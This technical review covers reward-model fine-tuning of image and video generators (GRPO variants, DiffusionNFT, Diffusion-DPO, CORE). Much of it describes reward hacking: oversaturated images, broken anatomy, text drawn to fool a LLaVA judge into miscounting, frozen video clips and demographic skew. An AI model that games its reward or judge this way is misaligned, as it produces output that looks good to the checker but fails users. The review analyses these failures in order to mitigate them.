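Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.15 and their standard deviation is 0.112, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes every denoising step that led to the third and fourth images more probable, with three times as much weight on the fourth, and makes the steps that led to the first and second less probable.

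Each of those steps landed at the network's predicted position plus some random noise. To make a step more probable, the update moves the prediction towards where the noise carried the image. The generator therefore learns to produce regularly what appeared by chance in the best images. This improves hands if the fourth image won because its hands were well drawn, but it makes images glossier if that image won because of a sheen that the reward model overrates.

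Only relative scores matter, so the third image gets a positive advantage even if all four are poor. The advantages would be the same if the scores were ten times closer together. The later method Pref-GRPO tries to avoid magnifying tiny score gaps in this way.

GRPO then maximises, averaged over images and steps,

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

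where ρ is a step's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the generator made the image. Once a step behind the fourth image has become 1 + ε times as probable as it was, the first term gives no further benefit for raising it. This keeps one lucky group from changing the model too much.

### From a deterministic to a random sampler

A flow model normally has no step probabilities to put into ρ. Its sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced it with a random sampler. (Several of them had worked on VideoReward.) For a step of length h, their update is

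$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1\Big]+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\epsilon$$

The first part, x_t − h v_θ, is the ordinary deterministic step. The last term adds fresh noise ε, scaled by σ_t. The middle term compensates by removing a little of x̂₁ = x_t + (1 − t)v_θ, the network's estimate of the noise already in the image. In the limit of very short steps, the deterministic and random samplers produce the same distribution of images at every noise level. Each random step is Gaussian with a known mean, which makes both ρ and the KL term easy to calculate.

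The random sampler matches the deterministic one only approximately when steps are long. In a ten-step run at t = 0.5, with the noise setting Liu and colleagues used, the noise coefficient should fall from 0.50 to 0.40. Assuming a perfect noise estimate, the random sampler lowers it to 0.35, then adds fresh noise that raises it to about 0.415. Such small excesses fit what Liu and colleagues saw. Their 40-step random samples looked the same as deterministic ones, but ten-step samples had drifting colours and blurred details.

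Training used ten-step samples, although users get images made with the full 40 steps, because GRPO depends only on how the images in a group compare. With 24 images per prompt, this takes 240 steps per prompt instead of 960, and training ran more than four times faster without a loss of final reward. The amount of added noise also affected training. With too little, the images in a group were too similar to learn from, and with too much, they were so poor that the reward fell to zero.

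Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, made the same conversion independently at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, and applied it to video as well as images. All samples in a group start from the same initial noise, so their scores differ only because of the noise added during generation. Xue and colleagues report that different starting noises led to unstable training and reward hacking in video. They train on a random 60% of the steps, and they omit the KL term by default because it made little difference in their experiments. With several rewards, they calculate each advantage separately and add them up, so that a reward with a wide range of scores does not dominate the others.

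Several later variants use the random sampler less. MixGRPO uses it only within a window that moves along the denoising path, and *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids converting to a random sampler.

### Training on the forward noising process

The methods described so far work on the reverse process, from noise to image. DiffusionNFT works on the forward process, which adds noise to finished images as the original training did. It keeps only the final images and their scores, so any sampler can generate the images.

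The first step converts each score into a number r between 0 and 1:

$$r=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{raw}}-\text{mean}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Z is a scaling constant. If Z is 0.15, the four images from the earlier example get r = 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Training then adds random noise to each image, and the true velocity v is known because the noise and the image are both known. Zheng and colleagues build two predictions from the current network's output v_θ and that of the version that generated the images, v_old:

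$$v^+=(1-\gamma)\,v_{\text{old}}+\gamma\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\gamma)\,v_{\text{old}}-\gamma\,v_\theta$$

(γ is β in their paper, but has nothing to do with the weight on KL divergence.) The positive prediction v⁺ moves from the old output towards the new one, and the negative prediction v⁻ moves the same distance in the opposite direction. The loss asks each to match the true velocity, with weights that depend on the score:

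$$r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2$$

For a single noisy image, the value of v_θ that minimises this loss is

$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2r-1}{\gamma}\,(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

With γ = 1, the best image (r = 1) moves the prediction all the way to that image's own velocity, as in ordinary training. The worst image (r = 0) moves it equally far in the opposite direction, and an image of average quality (r = ½) leaves it unchanged. Lowering γ to 0.1, the faster of the two settings that Zheng and colleagues use, makes these shifts ten times larger. The real network averages the shifts over every image that could have produced the same noisy input.

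DiffusionNFT needs both halves of its loss. Without the negative half, rewards collapsed almost immediately. Replacing the model that generates the images with the newest version after every round also made rewards unstable, so DiffusionNFT moves it only part of the way toward that version. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path.

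### DPO for diffusion and flow models

In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Wallace, Dang and colleagues found a way to approximate the output probabilities that DPO needs. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, adds noise to both images in a comparison and measures how well the network predicts that noise, on the principle that a model predicts noise more accurately in images it considers probable. In the notation of flow models, let e be the squared error of the predicted velocity, with w for the winning image and l for the losing one. The loss is

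$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(-\kappa\big[(e^w_\theta-e^w_{\text{ref}})-(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where κ is a constant that grows with β. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.50 on both images, and the policy's is 0.48 on the winner and 0.53 on the loser. The bracket is −0.05. If κ is 20, the policy implies a 73% preference for the winner and the loss is 0.31.

Errors of 0.51 and 0.56 would give the same loss, although the policy is now worse at both images. The loss falls whenever the gap between the errors widens, so training can lower the loss while the generator moves away from both the good image and the bad one. Zheng and colleagues add that the approximations behind this substitution introduce a systematic bias.

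Diffusion-DPO can train entirely on stored comparisons. An *online* version generates new images during training, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring images in each group for comparison.

### Requirements, cost and stability

| Family | Reward needed during training | Data needed | Main cost | Reported instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradients | Differentiable score | Fresh samples | Memory | Near-identical or noisy images |
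| Policy gradients | Any score | Fresh samples with their intermediate steps | Generating groups of images | Failure when the sampler adds too much noise |
| Forward process | Any score | Fresh finished images | Generating groups of images | Collapse without the negative half |
| DPO | None, for stored comparisons | Stored or fresh comparisons | Collecting comparisons | Collapse when β is very small |

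When Zhang and colleagues trained each method on 128 graphics processors, ReFL took 6.9 hours to converge, DRaFT 8.4 and their policy-gradient method 12.1. Zheng and colleagues found that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO, depending on the reward. Video requires more computing power. Xue and colleagues used 64 processors for text-to-video, compared with 8 for the older Stable Diffusion models.

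The evidence on DPO is less consistent. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS-v2.1, a later version of the HPSv2 reward model, and used the same model to score the results. The score rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO, 0.357 with ReFL, 0.297 with DDPO and only 0.241 with online DPO. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, which also measured the trained reward, online DPO improved steadily and came second to Flow-GRPO. Its very small gain in the first comparison may therefore reflect that set-up. Neither comparison shows which method produces the best pictures, because the method that raises the trained reward fastest may also exploit it fastest.

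### Gains on the trained reward and elsewhere

The next table shows each gain on the trained reward separately from the result on a measure that training did not optimise. GenEval scores images by rules that use an object detector, DeQA is a model that rates distortions and damaged textures, and the CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Method and generator | Trained reward | Change in trained reward | Other evaluator |
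|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval rules | GenEval 0.63 → 0.95 | DeQA 4.07 → 4.01 |
| Flow-GRPO, same generator | Accuracy of written text | 0.59 → 0.92 | DeQA 4.07 → 4.06 |
| DanceGRPO, FLUX | HPS-v2.1 | 0.304 → 0.372 | GenEval 0.659 → 0.561 |
| DanceGRPO, FLUX | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | HPS-v2.1 0.304 → 0.343; CLIP 0.405 → 0.427 | GenEval 0.659 → 0.687 |
| DanceGRPO, HunyuanVideo | VideoReward's visual and motion quality | Motion 1.37 → 3.85 | Artists preferred the trained model |
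| DiffusionNFT, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval and four others | GenEval 0.63 → 0.94 | ImageReward 0.85 → 1.49 |

Flow-GRPO's gain on GenEval extends to objects and counts it was not trained on. Liu and colleagues trained a version on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, and accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on images with two to four objects, accuracy on images with five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, although the score for textures fell slightly. These scores are all measured automatically, and an object detector can confirm that a bench is to the left of a bear even when the bear looks wrong.

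Xue and colleagues report a 181% gain in motion quality. The percentage means little because the zero point of such a reward is arbitrary. If ten were added to every score, the same gain would be 22%. The gain was also measured with the reward used to train the model. The artists' judgments of clips from 200 prompts are better evidence that the videos improved.

DiffusionNFT raised a model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps, but the starting score was unusually low because Zheng and colleagues had switched off *classifier-free guidance*. Generators normally use this technique, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With guidance on, the model scores 0.63 before DiffusionNFT training, so a user would see a smaller improvement. The rise in ImageReward came from a separate run that combined five rewards. Two of them, PickScore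 and HPS-v2.1, were trained on human preferences much like those used to train ImageReward. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that such a rise could partly reflect biases the reward models share.

### Are reward gradients easier to hack?

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients. Their evidence comes from training Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageReward as the reward. People compared images to rank the methods, and a separate model scored the images' aesthetics. *Reward-weighted* training, also in the table, fine-tunes the generator on the original model's images, giving more weight to images with higher rewards.

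| Method | ImageReward (trained) | Aesthetic score | Human rank among five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

ReFL had by far the highest reward, but people ranked it fourth, which is a sign of over-optimisation. However, it had also raised the reward much more than the policy-gradient method had, so this comparison can't show that gradients were the cause. DRaFT is a fairer test because its reward was almost the same as the policy-gradient method's. People still ranked DRaFT lower, and its aesthetic score fell below the original model's. This supports the hypothesis, but Zhang and colleagues' method also included ordinary training on captioned images to limit over-optimisation, which may explain part of the difference.

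Later experiments show that reward hacking doesn't require the reward's gradients. Flow-GRPO uses only the reward's scores, but when Liu and colleagues removed the KL penalty and trained on GenEval's rules, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.44. GenEval reached 0.95 with or without the penalty, so removing it didn't increase the reward. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, image quality held up, but different starting noises produced almost identical pictures. DRaFT's developers had seen a similar collapse with an aesthetic reward. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional hacking on certain prompts.

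Xue and colleagues had similar trouble with DanceGRPO. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone gave images an unnatural, "oily" look and made FLUX worse at following prompts, which lowered its GenEval score. Adding the CLIP score to the reward reversed that drop. Yang and colleagues' DiT-Reward runs, which also used a form of GRPO, ended in reward hacking too. By 2026, the survey by Liu, He and Li listed eight methods meant to limit the problem in GRPO training, including GARDO, which penalises images whose scores are uncertain.

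There is less evidence of reward hacking in DiffusionNFT. Zheng and colleagues describe collapses in which the reward itself fell, so these were training failures rather than hacking. Their single-reward comparisons with Flow-GRPO track the trained reward, which cannot reveal hacking, and in the run with five rewards the other evaluators' scores improved. But nothing in the method protects it from a faulty score. Suppose an artefact wrongly earns r = 1 and an ordinary picture earns r = ½. Reweighting the generator's images by r doubles the artefact's odds, and ten rounds of this would multiply them by about a thousand.

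Gradients may still affect how quickly hacking begins and what it looks like. Zhang and colleagues show images from ReFL and DRaFT that are over-detailed and full of fine-grained noise. A gradient can push the generator directly toward a pixel pattern that raises the score, even one it would almost never produce by chance. A method that uses only scores must first generate something close to that pattern. Measuring the effect would require training the same generator on the same reward with and without the reward's gradients, then having people compare the results at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The DRaFT comparison comes closest, but it matches the two methods only on reward.

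## Reward hacking in image generators

The faults that reward hacking causes in images depend largely on the reward. Aesthetic and preference scores tend to produce garish colours and too much detail, while rewards from object detectors tend to produce plain scenes with one object in the middle. Broken limbs and merged objects occur with all of these rewards. Researchers have also reported garbled lettering and a drift to photorealism in the generator FLUX.2.

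Hong and colleagues compared rewards most directly. They trained Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek image generator that produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces a sentence, so its faults can't come from denoising. One run used HPSv2 (called HPS in the paper) as the reward. A second used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are present. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, during which eight automatic evaluators scored the images.

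In the HPS run, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, while measures of whether the image contained the right objects and matched the prompt fell. In the ORM run, as in the detector run, the trained score rose while the HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell. PickScore, VQAScore (another measure of how well an image fits its prompt) and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. PickScore predicts human choices, as HPS does, so a real gain in human preference should have raised both scores.

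The HPS run began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, so Hong and colleagues plot only the steps before the collapse. The reward hacking occurred during those steps, when HPS rose while other scores fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but HPS still dominated the training and the images stayed oversaturated.

The images were consistent with the scores. The HPS-trained model produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours but misplaced objects. The models trained on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler, less varied scenes centred on the objects in the prompt. Such scenes score well with a detector because it finds objects more easily on a plain background and does not score the rest of the picture. All four runs produced structural faults, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

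### Why broken structure survives

Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and defective images help to explain the structural faults. Both images in a pair have the same prompt. The table shows each reward's accuracy, which is how often it scored the clean image higher, with a tie counted as half right.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
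| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. HPS is therefore no better than guessing on these pairs. The aesthetic score is slightly worse, so training on it could reinforce defects like these. Grounding DINO's weakness is that it produces many ties. It was right in 46 of the 59 pairs to which it gave different scores.

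Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of the answer "no" as the score. Only the wording of the question is tuned, and the model stays unchanged. An automatic procedure collects images that the model misjudges, proposes new wordings in response, and keeps those that best separate clean images from defective ones. The original question asked only about unrealistic artefacts, whereas an optimised version lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic style.

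This tuning used about 200 labelled samples. Hong and colleagues do not report a separate test set, so the 80% may have been measured partly on images used to tune the wording. The training results are better evidence. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of their rewards and tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the images. Each cell below gives the rating without ArtifactReward, then with it, for the one-billion-parameter (1B) and seven-billion-parameter (7B) versions of Janus-Pro.

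| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

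Realism improved in every case. The aesthetic rating fell by 0.065 to 0.088 when the reward included HPS, and otherwise rose or barely changed. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. The pattern supports this explanation, because HPS was the reward that had exaggerated colour. Even after the drop, the HPS-trained models had higher aesthetic ratings than the original models.

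The table also shows that every reward, including HPS, made the smaller model more realistic than it was before training. In the larger model, only HPS lowered realism, from 0.547 to 0.475. A weak generator can apparently still improve with a reward that has serious blind spots, while a stronger one has less room to improve and more realism to lose.

On EvalAlign, which measures how realistic images are and how well they match the prompt, training on HPS lowered the smaller model's score slightly, from 0.764 to 0.757, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.930. On a third benchmark, the gains were smaller, and the score of the larger model trained on HPS and Grounding DINO fell negligibly. All three benchmarks use models as judges, and ArtifactReward is itself a vision-language model, so it may miss the same flaws they do. Human ratings would be better evidence of whether the images improved.

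### The same comparisons, different faults

Some of a reward model's faults come from sources other than the people whose choices it learned. In training runs by Yang and colleagues, hacking became visible at a similar stage under DiT-Reward and HPSv3 but took partly different forms, even though both reward models had learned from the same comparisons.

In both the HPSv3 and DiT-Reward runs, faces and objects became stiff and turned to face the viewer, invented details accumulated, and the pictures converged on a few styles and followed the prompt less closely. The HPSv3 run also drifted towards strong saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colours and shapes. The DiT-Reward run kept the overall structure of the scene better, but it could produce muted colours, faces where none belonged and a weaker match to the prompt. A reviewer who had learned from the HPSv3 run to look for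 oversaturation would have missed the muted pictures.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the networks the two rewards are built on. The image generator inside DiT-Reward may encode more about how objects hold together, and the vision-language model inside HPSv3 may be better at following instructions. The judges' ratings are consistent with this. On average, GPT-5 rated the DiT-Reward run 0.38 points out of ten higher on realism but 0.09 lower on prompt alignment. Each reward had only one run, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The shared faults are harder to trace to a single cause, because the two runs used the same starting generator, training method and comparisons.

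During training, the average DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a six-point gap means people should prefer the later image 99.8% of the time. But the scores from both outside judges peaked while the DiT-Reward score was still rising, and the reward model's developers could see that its rising score did not reflect real improvements.

### Writing that misleads the judge

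An older failure involved a judge model that interpreted images too literally. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues wanted to make images match their prompts better without collecting human comparisons. They had LLaVA, an early vision-language model, write a short description of each generated image. A second program measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. This measure was the reward, so the image affected it only through LLaVA's description.

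Researchers often illustrate this weakness with an image generator that was prompted to draw a certain number of animals. The generator learned to add writing that resembled the number instead of drawing that many animals, and LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of how many animals there were. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Writing a number is much easier for a generator than arranging that many separate animals, and it received just as high a reward.

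This example differs from the structural faults in Hong and colleagues' runs, where the rewards mostly failed to detect a defect. LLaVA detected the writing but misinterpreted it. Newer judges count better, but one that can read text in a picture may still give that text too much weight.

### Narrower styles

Most rewards score each image on its own, so 24 nearly identical pictures can score as high as 24 varied ones. If one style scores slightly higher than the rest, training can push the model to use it everywhere and drop the others. Flow-GRPO, for example, produced nearly identical pictures when trained on PickScore without a KL penalty.

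The style a reward model favors can come from its training data. Black and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, in which the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. A generator can score higher by making an ordinary subject look like artwork, whether or not the user asked for that. Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that preference models hinder deliberately unattractive art, and point out that abstract artwork and faces with negative expressions receive lower rewards. Their position paper is cited in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026).

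Several methods from the past two years add variety to the reward itself. The survey by Liu, He and Li describes DiverseGRPO, which sorts the images for a prompt into clusters of similar content and gives each image a bonus of

$$\frac{\lambda}{|C_i|}$$

where |C_i| is the number of images in its cluster and λ sets the size of the bonus. If 20 of 24 images fall into one cluster and four into another, each of the four gets a bonus five times as large. According to the survey, this raised a standard measure of diversity by 13% to 18% without a loss of quality. Another method, DRIFT, raised diversity by 9% to 43% at the same level of alignment. These gains suggest that ordinary training gives up variety it could have kept, but the survey has no figures for the untrained generators, so they don't show how much variety training removed in the first place. The cluster bonus also has a loophole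 of its own, because an image with a strange defect may form a cluster by itself and collect the largest bonus.

### Who appears in the pictures

Narrowing can affect the people in the pictures as well as the style. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues sorted generated people into four skin-tone groups and measured how far the shares were from an even split, where 0 means all four groups are equally common. Training Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward raised the value from 0.567 to 0.659. If one group dominates and the other three are equally common, that is a rise in the dominant group's share from 74% to 82%. A model trained jointly on ImageReward, skin-tone diversity and object detection reached 0.499, more even than the original, and kept most of the gain in ImageReward.

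More recent work traces part of the narrowing to the people who make the comparisons. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Of those two, participants tended to give the higher rank to the one they later rated as more attractive. This happened even when they were told to judge image quality, though the effect was stronger when they were told to judge by aesthetic preference. Because participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, the ranking may have influenced their ratings.

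The reward models showed the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, such as age, hair colour and attractiveness, and recorded how the scores changed. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward. The edits to attractiveness may have changed other features too, but HPSv3 scores also correlated with attractiveness on real, unedited photographs (0.35).

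Generators acquired the same tendency through training. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. In both runs, a classifier's estimate of attractiveness rose over three rounds of training, and the faces became noticeably younger and more often female. In the PickScore run, non-white faces commonly became white. Both generators are old and were trained using the reward's gradients, so newer generators trained with GRPO might change less, or differently.

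Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the request. If a user asks only for a face, the reward model may be correctly predicting people's biased choices. If a user asks for an unattractive face, a more attractive one is wrong. Mannering and colleagues tested that case with ReNO, which raises the score by adjusting the starting noise without changing the generator's parameters. With HPSv2.1 as the reward and a prompt for an unattractive face, the estimated attractiveness of images from PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 is supposed to take the prompt into account, but its score rose as the images matched the prompt less.

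Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used ReNO to study race and gender. They gave three generators prompts that mentioned neither, such as a doctor working at a hospital, and chose starting noises that produced people of particular groups. Of the images that a classifier originally labelled as showing Asian, Black or Latino people, it labelled 89% as White after the noise was optimised with HPS as the reward, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Images of White people overwhelmingly stayed White.

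Generators often show White people by default for such prompts, so the images might have drifted back to that default under any optimisation. Two further results make this explanation less likely. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score instead of raising it, the images mostly kept their original non-White classification. They also used HPS and ImageReward to score existing sets of closely matched images of different people, and both models ranked images of White people highest, even for descriptions such as "dishonest".

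Optimising for PickScore also raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These experiments show which images the rewards favour, but they changed only the noise. A generator trained on the same rewards might not shift as far, especially with a penalty for drift.

The biases also differ between reward models. ImageReward had the weakest link to attractiveness in Mannering and colleagues' tests, but it strongly shifted the race of the people depicted in Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests. It also turned more than 39% of the images of women into images of men. HPSv2.1 had the opposite effect on gender when Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 portraits, turning 61 men into women and three women into men. Even versions of the same reward model can differ. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study mainly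 of video generators, compared image reward models with CLIP and found a large shift in gender bias for HPSv2.0, but no significant average shift for HPSv2.1 or PickScore. Developers therefore have to test for these biases again when they switch or update a reward model.

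## Reward hacking in video generators

A video needs convincing frames and convincing movement, but many rewards measure the look of the frames much better than the movement. Movement is also hard to generate well. A running dog's legs must cross without merging and its fur must keep its pattern, while a video of a dog standing still needs little more than one good picture, repeated. In *Video Generation Models*, a survey of post-training, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) add that small errors in single frames build up over time and that reliable labels for temporal qualities are scarce and expensive. Developers therefore rely on proxy measures, and a nearly still clip scores well on many of them.

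VBench, a widely used set of automatic video tests, scores how consistent the subject stays between frames and how smooth the motion is. A frozen picture scores very well on both. To offset this, VBench also measures *dynamic degree*, the percentage of clips that contain substantial movement.

Generators can also lose motion when trained without a reward, so a still clip is not by itself a sign of reward hacking. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion on real clips by ordinary supervised training, and the model's dynamic degree fell from 67 to 33. Its FVD, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real videos that depends mostly on how the frames look, improved from 396 to 323 (lower is better).

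### Rewards for frames and rewards for motion

In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that produces a video in order, a few frames at a time. Their reward model, ImageReward, scores single images, so it has no information about how one frame follows from another. Applying it to randomly chosen frames reduced the amount of motion by more than 10 percentage points. Frames caught in mid-movement are often blurred or awkward, so holding a good pose is probably an easy way to raise the score.

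They then scored only the last frame, which preserved motion better. This reward still doesn't measure motion, so a clip that ends on a good picture of a dog scores the same whether the dog ran there or stood there throughout. The generator had learned to produce motion earlier, by imitating about 1,400 samples from a slower model, and scoring only one frame did less to train that motion away.

Rewarding motion directly can cause the opposite problem. Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell real footage from generated footage by how patterns of brightness move between neighbouring frames. When they used this network as a fixed reward, VBench's combined motion score rose from 85.9 to 91.0, but appearance fell from 83.7 to 81.6 and FVD worsened from 396 to 503. They note that flickering textures can satisfy such a reward without real movement. They then added a second reward that follows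 points through the whole clip, retrained both rewards on the generator's newest clips, and matched the noise levels of the two training losses. Appearance recovered to 83.6 and FVD to 402, but the motion score fell to 87.0, losing most of the gain that had accompanied the hacking.

### A fixed reward inside the generator

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a video generator's clips losing motion when it is trained on a learned reward. Decoding every clip to score it takes a lot of compute, so a *latent reward model* scores the clip while it is still compressed and noisy, much as DiT-Reward does for images. Su and colleagues built one on the internal features of Wan2.1, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, fitted it to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and froze it. They then trained the generator to raise the reward model's score.

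With no other term in the objective, the reward reached about 0.95 out of 1 within 20 updates. The clips began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. A supervised anchor, meaning continued ordinary training on real videos, slowed the decline:

| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Mean score, real clips | Mean score, generated clips |
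|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

The last two columns come from a separate test of 256 real and 256 generated clips at one noise level. Of the 72 clips on which VBench measured motion, the number with substantial movement fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency improved, as it would when clips have less movement. A developer who watched only that score and the reward would have seen steady progress.

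The paper's figures do not all agree. In another table, the fixed-reward run at step 500 has an almost unchanged dynamic degree of 67.06 but an imaging quality of only 60.01. A plot of the anchored reward shows no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. The clips got worse in both tables, but which quality suffers first and how far the reward rises may vary between runs.

Su and colleagues attribute the high scores of generated clips to "distributional escape". Training pushed the generator's clips away from the kind the reward model had learned to rank from its preference data, so their scores were only extrapolations. In the reward model's features, real and generated clips separated almost completely, with only 1.3% of each clip's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. The generated clips also clustered beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones.

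Escape explains why the gap between generated and real clips grew from 0.115 to 0.241, but not why it existed at step 0, before training began. The initial gap more likely arose because the preference pairs never compared this generator's clips with real ones, so the reward model was never trained on which should score higher.

Su and colleagues argue that latent rewards are especially quick to fail. Small changes to a continuous representation can shift the score, no decoder stands in between, and the gradient passes through only one denoising step. The reward model also reads the generator's own layers, so an update can change the features it reads as well as the clip. They compared reward models built on four different layers:

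| Layer | Updates until dynamic degree fell below 30 | Correlation with imaging quality | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4% |
| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2% |
| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6% |

The reward model on layer 16 was more accurate than the one on layer 4 but failed sooner. The correlation between reward and quality on generated clips correctly ranks all four reward models by how soon they failed. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the earlier evidence that accuracy on stored comparisons only weakly predicts how a reward model behaves under optimisation.

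### Updating the reward alongside the generator

CORE, the remedy in the same paper, gives the reward model ten updates on the generator's newest clips before each update of the generator. The reward model's loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\ell_{\text{gen}}-\ell_{\text{good}}}\big)+\tfrac12\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\ell_{\text{poor}}-\ell_{\text{good}}}\big)$$

where ℓ is the score before conversion to a number between 0 and 1. Both terms are Bradley–Terry penalties. The first trains the model to score a good real clip above the newest generated one, and the second to score it above a poor real clip, such as one with unstable motion. Without the second term, the model could learn only to tell real from generated, using artefacts that no viewer would notice.

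The main term in the generator's loss is max(0, ℓ_good − ℓ_gen), where ℓ_good is the score of the real clip and ℓ_gen is the score of the clip generated from the same prompt. The term is zero once the generated clip scores as high as the real one, so raising its score further does not reduce the term. The term was zero on 44% of the generator's updates. A second term pulls the generated clip's features towards those of the real clip, and a third continues ordinary training on real videos.

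Updating the reward model did not prevent collapse by itself. In versions with a fixed target score and no pull towards real features, dynamic degree first rose to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, then fell to between 17 and 19. The updated reward model scored both real and generated clips at about 0.55, so the generator could not reach the target of 0.9, and training kept pushing it towards that score. When training started from the same point, dynamic degree ended at 57 with the fixed target and 69 with the relative target.

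The complete method reached a dynamic degree of 86.72 at step 600 and raised the total VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92. Its imaging quality was 64.40, still below the original model's 67.91, and two similar runs in the appendix reached only about 61. Su and colleagues attribute some of the extra motion to the generator copying camera and object movement from the matching real clips.

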